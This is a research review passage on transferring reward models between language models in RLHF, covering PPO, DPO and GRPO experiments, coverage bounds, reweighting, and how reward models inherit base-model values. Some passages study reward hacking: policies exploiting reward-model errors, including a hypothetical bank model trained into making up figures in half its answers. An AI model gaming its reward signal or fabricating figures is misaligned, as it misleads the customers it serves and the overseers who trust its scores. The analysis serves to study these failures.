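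Malik and colleagues then trained the same policy 17 times, each time with a different reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives the mean result for each type of reward model. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

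| Reward model built from | Preference data | Runs | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with labels reversed | 3 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the Tulu policy's answers, but training with them raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the first group. Benchmark scores within the first group ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but these differences had almost no effect on the trained policy's score. Across the 14 reward models with correct labels, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's score is −0.72. The negative sign partly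 reflects which reward models Malik and colleagues chose to include, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well.

Differences in data or settings don't explain the gap. With both datasets and identical settings, the policy scored 60.4 when trained with a Tulu-based reward model, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones. With the Tulu data alone, it scored 59.5 and 60.3 with Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one.

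Mismatched prompts also reduce the gain from PPO. The reward models in the third row were initialized from the policy itself but trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. They raised the policy's score by 3.7 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the first group.

The experiment covers only a narrow kind of transfer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. All 17 reward models also shared the policy's tokenizer, because Malik and colleagues found it complicated to run PPO with two tokenizers. Such a small change of lineage did a striking amount of damage, but the evidence is three runs on one policy, and it doesn't show how well a Qwen or Gemma reward model would have worked.

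### Why training is harsher than selection

Best-of-16 makes any answer at most 16 times as likely as before, because the policy must generate it in one of 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With the penalty Malik and colleagues used, β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's odds by *e*^20, or about 485 million, for each extra point of reward. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it pushes the policy toward answers the module overrates, including ones it never saw in training.

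Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on the resulting error:

| average module score − average true reward | ≤ *C* × √(module's mean squared error on its training texts).

Both averages on the left are over the answers that the policy now writes. *C* is the coverage coefficient,

*C* = √( average over training texts of (policy's probability / training probability)² ).

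It equals 1 when the policy's outputs have exactly the same mix of texts as the module's training data, and it grows as the policy produces more of the texts that were rare in that data.

Suppose that 1% of the answers in the bank's training data contained made-up figures, and that the module scores those answers 0.5 too high and all others correctly. Its root mean squared error is only 0.05. Training then leads model B to make up figures in half its answers, which gives *C* a value of about 5. The module looked accurate in testing, but it now overrates B's answers by 0.25 on average, which is about the largest error the bound allows.

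The same formula shows why best-of-N selection is safer. If the module was trained on the policy's own answers, selection can't raise *C* above √N, which is 4 for N = 16.

Tang and colleagues also show that *C* is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. The coefficient for prompts may help explain why the reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse in *RewardBench 2*.

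The bound is of little use for approving a particular module. Probability ratios multiply over the length of an answer, so *C* can become very large. If each token raises the average squared ratio by 5%, *C* reaches about 130 after 200 tokens. For rewards between 0 and 1, any bound above 1 is uninformative. Calculating the bound also requires the true rewards, which preference labels don't provide.

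### Weak signals and familiar styles

Unfamiliar text does not obviously explain why the Llama-based reward models failed. The Tulu preference data include the policy's own answers, and these reward models trained on the same texts as the successful ones. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so if a policy had improved and then collapsed by exploiting errors in its reward model, the reported score should still show the improvement. The policies trained with Llama-based reward models never improved much, which suggests that the reward signal was poor from early on.

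One possible reason is low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues proved can slow reinforcement learning even when the ranking is accurate. A Llama-based reward model might rank Tulu's answers well but give them similar scores, which would affect PPO but not best-of-16.

Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with β lowered to 0.0325, and the gap remained. The lower β would compensate for scores about a third smaller than those of the Tulu-based reward models, but not for scores half as large. Measuring the spread of each reward model's scores on the policy's answers would be an easy way to test whether a difference in score scale explains the gap.

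Another possible reason is that reward models prefer writing like their base model's. Malik and colleagues compared rankings of eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The preference remained among reward models trained on the same data. A Llama-based reward model may therefore pull a Tulu policy toward Llama's style without making its answers more correct.

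### Successful transfers

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, improved a Llama 3 policy and a Llama-based reward model in turn, then used the reward model to train Mistral 7B Instruct with one round of direct preference optimisation (DPO). *RewardBench 2* did not test this kind of transfer, between model families with different tokenizers. The table gives Mistral's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

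| Reward model | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral) | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Original | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| After one update with the Llama policy | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| After two updates | 46.8 | 51.0 |

The 22.6 points that the original reward model had already added are better evidence for portability than the 4.8 points that the updates added, which Shi and colleagues emphasise. The updates raised the raw win rate by 8.2 points, so part of that gain probably came from longer answers. Shi and colleagues did not train Mistral with a Mistral-based reward model, which might have done even better.

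Gorbett and Shirazi trained small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using an answer's log-probability under a second model as the reward. This second model, the verifier, was usually Gemma 3n E4B and stayed frozen. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Each model beat the version of itself from before this training, in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons.

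They also say their trained OLMo model matches a version tuned with DPO. It won only 44% of direct comparisons with that version, although the two did about equally well against a third model.

Gorbett and Shirazi argue that a verifier from another family is harder to exploit, because a model rewarded for its own confidence will become more certain of its errors and a different model is less likely to share them. Their results are consistent with this. With Qwen2.5 0.5B as the policy, the win rate against the untrained model was 63.0% when the policy served as its own verifier and 70.0% with a Gemma 4 verifier. But the Gemma model was also the largest of the eight verifiers they tried, so its size may explain the advantage. A verifier with random weights still gave 55.8%, so some of the gain does not come from the verifier's judgement.

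A policy could also exploit this reward by always writing the verifier's single most likely answer, which gives the highest average log-probability whether or not the answer is good. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse onto such answers, but they did not test long training runs.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, monitored how well a reward held up as a new policy changed. Their judge is a 26-billion-weight model that reads a maths problem and an answer and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, including Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini:

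reward = σ( *a* × log-odds of the judge's probability + *b* ).

They fitted *a* and *b* once, then used the reward to train Qwen3 1.7B by GRPO for 100 steps.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge built on the same 27B model | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

On 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the calibrated judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The average reward from the calibrated judge stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit that judge's errors.

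It is less clear whether calibration made the reward portable. The ordinary judge also trained the policy successfully, and the 1.3-point difference between the two could be due to chance. The judge and the policy are both Qwen models, so the experiment tested transfer to a new policy but not to a new model family. Maths answers are also easier to judge than, say, the tone of a letter.

These runs also show how low reward variance can limit training. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a perfect judge of the final answer could provide almost no training signal from them.

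The judge did worse on problems the policy usually failed, giving an average probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. The reward for these problems also included partial credit, and it averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, where an answer key would give 1 and 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training on the same problems with the answer key.

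### Does the training method explain the conflict?

| Study | Module compared with the policy | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Same size, same base, different later training | PPO on new answers | Small gains |
| Shi and colleagues | Similar size, different family | One round of DPO | Large gain |
| Gorbett and Shirazi | Several times larger, usually a different family | GRPO on new answers | Small to moderate gains |
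| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 15 times larger, same family | GRPO on new answers | As good as the answer key |

The training method probably explains much of the difference between the first two studies. In one round of DPO, the reward model ranks answers that the policy wrote before the round began, so it never has to score the unusual answers that training might produce. DPO also uses only which of two answers scored higher, not by how much. In both respects it resembles best-of-N, at which the Llama-based reward models excelled.

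The method can't explain everything, since the two GRPO studies also scored new answers throughout training. Their judges were much larger than the policies, and a more capable judge may make fewer errors for the policy to exploit. GRPO may also help, because Gorbett and Shirazi's version divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which amplifies small differences between scores. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor succeeded without this step.

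No experiment has trained the same policy with the same reward model by both PPO and DPO. A simple test would be to run one round of DPO on Tulu using the Llama-based reward models from *RewardBench 2*. Good results would suggest that the reward models' rankings were sound and that PPO was the problem.

### The most accurate judge may not be the best trainer

A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, even when both are from the same model family. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge pairs of stories. On a fixed set of human stories, judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than those that gave only a verdict.

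The researchers then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to compare. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge produced the better policy even though it was less accurate. The average difference at the policies' best points was 126 Elo, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Additional training also made one reasoning judge worse at training policies, even though its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300.

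These rankings depend on a 32B Qwen3 model that also gives only verdicts, so it may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. High ratings also did not guarantee good writing, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line.

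Larger judges generally produced better policies. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B verdict-only judge with a 14B one raised the policy's best rating from 1,488 to 1,719. This supports the idea that the large judges in the GRPO studies succeeded partly because of their size.

The finding means that a drop in the reward model's accuracy on the target model's answers does not reliably predict how training will go. Raychev and colleagues chose among judges by training policies with them, and a developer could do the same on a small scale.

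### Reusing the preference data

Malik and colleagues recommend reusing a good reward model's recipe instead of the reward model itself. The bank would build a new reward model from model B, using the preference pairs it already has. This needs no new labels, but it requires B's weights and another training run. The answers in those pairs would also still be A's, which may be unlike B's.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address that problem by giving each pair a weight. They developed the method for a policy that drifts away from its starting point during training, but the same formula applies to a new target:

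weight = [ target(chosen) × target(rejected) ] / [ source(chosen) × source(rejected) ].

Each term in the ratio is a model's probability for a whole answer. If B is three times as likely as A to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times in the reward model's loss. With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs that B would have written. The human preference cancels in the ratio because it depends only on the two answers.

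The developer must know the probability that the source model gave to every answer. This is easy if one open model wrote them all, but preference datasets often mix answers from many models, some of them closed. The developer also needs the target model's probabilities. Different tokenizers are less of a problem, since each model can score the whole answer using its own tokenizer.

Extreme weights can also let a few pairs dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. A weight of 6 becomes 1.002 and a weight of a million becomes 1.014, so most pairs count almost equally.

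On a summarisation task, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. But a version that kept the original reward model and only moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy achieved about two thirds of that gain, reaching 67.5%. The experiment therefore gives only modest support for the reweighting, and none of the tests involved moving to a different model.

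### Features that look the same in both models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that needs labelled pairs from the source but only unlabelled text from the target. DIAL adds two small outputs to a language model. The reward output learns from the source pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other, called the critic, learns to score source texts high and target texts low. Meanwhile, the language model adjusts its internal features to bring the critic's average scores for the two groups as close together as possible.

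At each step, the training therefore combines two losses:

total loss = preference loss on source pairs + distance between source and target features.

If the method works, the reward depends on features that mean the same thing in both sets of texts. Under Wu and Choudhury's bound, the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus *K*/2 times the distance between the two sets. *K* measures how sharply the reward can change between similar texts.

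The theorem as stated also requires true preferences to be similar for similar texts. Suppose A's good answers give a customer's correct balance, £1,250, while B's bad answers give £1,520. The texts are almost identical, so the distance is small, and a reward model that scores the first highly will probably score the second highly too, even though it is wrong. Matching features could make this worse by hiding a real difference between the models, such as B's tendency to make up figures.

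In tests with a 2B Gemma model, *DIAL* raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when preferences moved from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when they moved from formal to noisy text. With only ten labelled safety examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The tests did not include applying a reward model trained on one language model's answers to another's, so it is unknown whether *DIAL* would help in that case.

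### Retraining on the target's answers

The most direct fix is to collect new preferences between the target model's answers. This addresses both unfamiliar text and unfamiliar errors, but human labels are expensive.

Shi and colleagues avoid the expense by using the policy's own progress as the label. They train the policy with the current reward model, then have the old and new versions answer the same prompts. They train the reward model to score the new version's answer higher, except where it already scores that answer much lower than the old version's. They mix these pairs with some of the earlier preference data, because a reward model trained only on the new pairs got slightly worse at judging in general.

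With one such update between two rounds of policy training, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with an unchanged reward model. The reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench also rose, from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two, almost entirely because it became better at judging reasoning.

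The labels are valid only if the policy has improved. If the policy has instead learned to exploit the reward model, training on the new pairs makes the reward model score the exploit even higher. The filter is unlikely to catch this because it relies on the same reward model's scores. Labels from people or an answer key would provide an independent check, and a small number may be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems to correct their judge's overconfidence.

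## Does a reward model carry the values of the model it was built from?

In tests with one-word answers, a reward model carries some of its base model's values. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can rank the same words differently because one was built from Llama and the other from Gemma. More preference data shrinks the difference but does not always remove it. A module moved to a target model from another family may therefore introduce preferences that were not in the training data, although no experiment has shown how much this affects the text the target generates.

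### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A question normally has too many possible answers to score them all, but asking for one word let them score every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

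Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference was systematic. They took ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3, and asked each one 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took two word lists from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For each reward model and question, they found the median rank of the words in each list.

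For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random Llama-based result for the best thing would rank agency words higher than a random Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

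The Gemma-based and Llama-based models overlap a lot. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. Both groups give "love" a high score, but the Llama-based models also give high scores to words such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than approval of authority. Only words about care showed the expected reversal between best and worst.

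Published reward models also differ in ways other than their base model. In the 2025 data, base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. This effect was no longer significant at the 5% level once Christian, Kirk and colleagues controlled for leaderboard position. Base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate because the three highest-ranked models in the sample were all Gemma-based and the next six were all Llama-based.

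### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so it predates any preference tuning.

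To search the whole vocabulary, they calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, weighting each log-ratio by probability to keep rare tokens from dominating:

score = ½ × (*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*),

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the token and *q* is Llama's.

They checked the formula by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, but the raw log-ratio did not.

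In a comparison of Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 models (1B to 70B) with Gemma 2 models (2B to 27B). The gap generally grew with model size, though part of this growth may be due to the scoring formula, which gives a larger score when a model puts more probability on its most likely word.

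### How much preference data does it take?

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same data and settings but different base models. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps.

When the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models were trained on 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "decision" lower. Training runs on a different dataset, Unified Feedback, used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. It took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference,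 and the choice of dataset mattered little.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two remained after 106,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly even though their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

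All the controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training every weight might erase more of the base model, but the experiment did not include this.

### Inherited ability is a separate matter

The choice of base model also affects a reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2. They trained each model in two ways, on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and on numerical ratings of the same answers. They report that replacing Llama 3 with the best base model of similar size improves accuracy on RewardBench by 3 to 14 percentage points.

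| Base models compared | Trained on pairs (%) | Trained on ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | 69.9 and 55.6 | 78.0 and 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B | 70.5 and 56.9 | 80.8 and 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 and 68.7 | 86.5 and 83.2 |

The 14-point difference is in the first row, where the Gemma model has twice as many weights as the Llama model. The second row is a fairer comparison, and there the difference falls from 13.6 points with training on pairs to 3.1 with training on ratings. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how well a base model learns from a few thousand pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues found training on pairs to be less stable than training on ratings.

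A benchmark may not reveal differences in values at all, though it reveals differences in ability as wrong answers, which a developer can respond to by choosing a better base. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer, and the reward models that put one or the other first were all on the same leaderboard, most of them near the top.

### From single words to whole answers

Reward models normally learn from full-length answers, so their scores for one-word answers can be strange. After the Skywork training, the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" question was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a legal term common in software licences, for the Qwen-based model and "groot" for the Llama-based model. A policy would hardly ever write either, so these scores would have little effect in practice. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found similar patterns when they used an optimisation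 method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but this is still far from scoring ordinary replies.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score 4,800 ordinary answers to real users' prompts. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable each answer was under that model than it typically was under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlations was about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with particular language models, some positive and some negative. Correlations of that size account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers.

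The origin of this style bias is unclear. It could come from the base model, which would fit Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models slightly favour their own lineage. It could also come from preference data written by those language models. Fein and colleagues reduced simpler biases, such as a length bias, by removing a single direction from the reward model's hidden states, but they class the style bias as too entangled with other signals for this kind of correction.

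Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied values in trained policies in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models what to say to a friend whose cake deserves, for example, one star out of five. From the replies, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and making a certain impression. They then tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The datasets shifted the weights, but Qwen continued to put more weight on being informative than Llama did with every combination of dataset and method.

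The measure of how much a speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, behaved differently. With DPO, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama lower. With PPO, both models ended near 0.7 on both datasets. The PPO runs used ArmoRM, a reward model built from Llama 3 8B, which may have pulled Qwen towards Llama's balance. PPO itself could equally be the cause, since Murthy and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a Qwen-based reward model. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether a reward model transfers values from its base model to a target model from another family.

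Values can pass between model families when one model is trained to imitate another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B models a political or other leaning and used them as teachers for smaller Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The students acquired the leanings even though the training texts contained no opinion questions.

### Would a logit offset import less?

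A logit offset should arguably carry over fewer of these leanings than a reward model that returns a single number. Suppose none of the bank's preference pairs bear on whether to end a letter with "Take charge of your money" or "We're here to help". The source base gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and tuning changes neither. The ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities is 1 for each phrase, so the offset is zero and leaves the target's own leaning between them as it was.

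A reward model built from the same source still has to score each phrase. It computes the score from the source's hidden states, without subtracting what was there before training. If it happens to score the first phrase 0.2 points higher, reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 would, at the optimum, multiply the target's odds of using that phrase by about 55.

Nobody appears to have tested this argument directly, but another experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues bears on it. Using survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans, they made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%. When they then tuned each version with DPO on an even mixture of both parties' answers, it stayed close to where it had started. An offset that subtracts the starting version should therefore contain little of its political leaning,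 as the argument predicts. This is only indirect support, because a model can keep giving the same answers while the probabilities behind them change.

When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, a roughly even mixture removed the leaning whichever version they started from. This is a problem for an offset, because the difference between the tuned and untuned models contains the reverse of the original leaning. Suppose a Llama source answers "freedom" 70% of the time and "love" 30%, and fine-tuning on balanced examples brings both to 50%. The offset multiplies the probability of "freedom" by 0.71 and that of "love" by 1.67. If a Gemma target already says "love" 70% of the time, the offset raises that figure to 84%, whereas direct tuning would have brought it to 50%.

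Which version is subtracted also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as abortion through preference training with PPO, DPO and a third method. The stances formed during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training on two popular datasets hardly changed them. An offset between a finished chat model and its pretrained base would therefore include the values from supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the checkpoint from just before preference training would leave most of those values out. It would also leave out instruction-following, so this narrower offset suits a target that already follows instructions.

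Subtraction can't remove all of the source model's influence, even with DPO. What a model learns from a preference pair about one subject affects its answers on others, and how it generalises depends on its existing representations. A Llama source and a Gemma source could learn different lessons about independence from the same customer service pairs, and each offset would include what its source had learned.

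*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones that share the same data, loss and starting model. An easy follow-up would be to repeat this with Llama and Gemma as starting models and score "Freedom" and "Love" with all four resulting reward models. The scores would show whether the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions is smaller for implicit rewards. Even if implicit reward models inherit less, that would not settle which kind to use, since they also lose more accuracy than ordinary ones on answers from a new policy.

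A developer who still has the preference pairs can look for inherited leanings without waiting for that result. The bank could train two reward models on its pairs, one from model A and one from model B, and compare their scores on B's letters. If they disagree about something the pairs never covered, such as the closing phrase, the base models are a likely cause, and the bank can collect a few pairs that cover it. Building only from B would avoid importing A's leanings but could reinforce B's.
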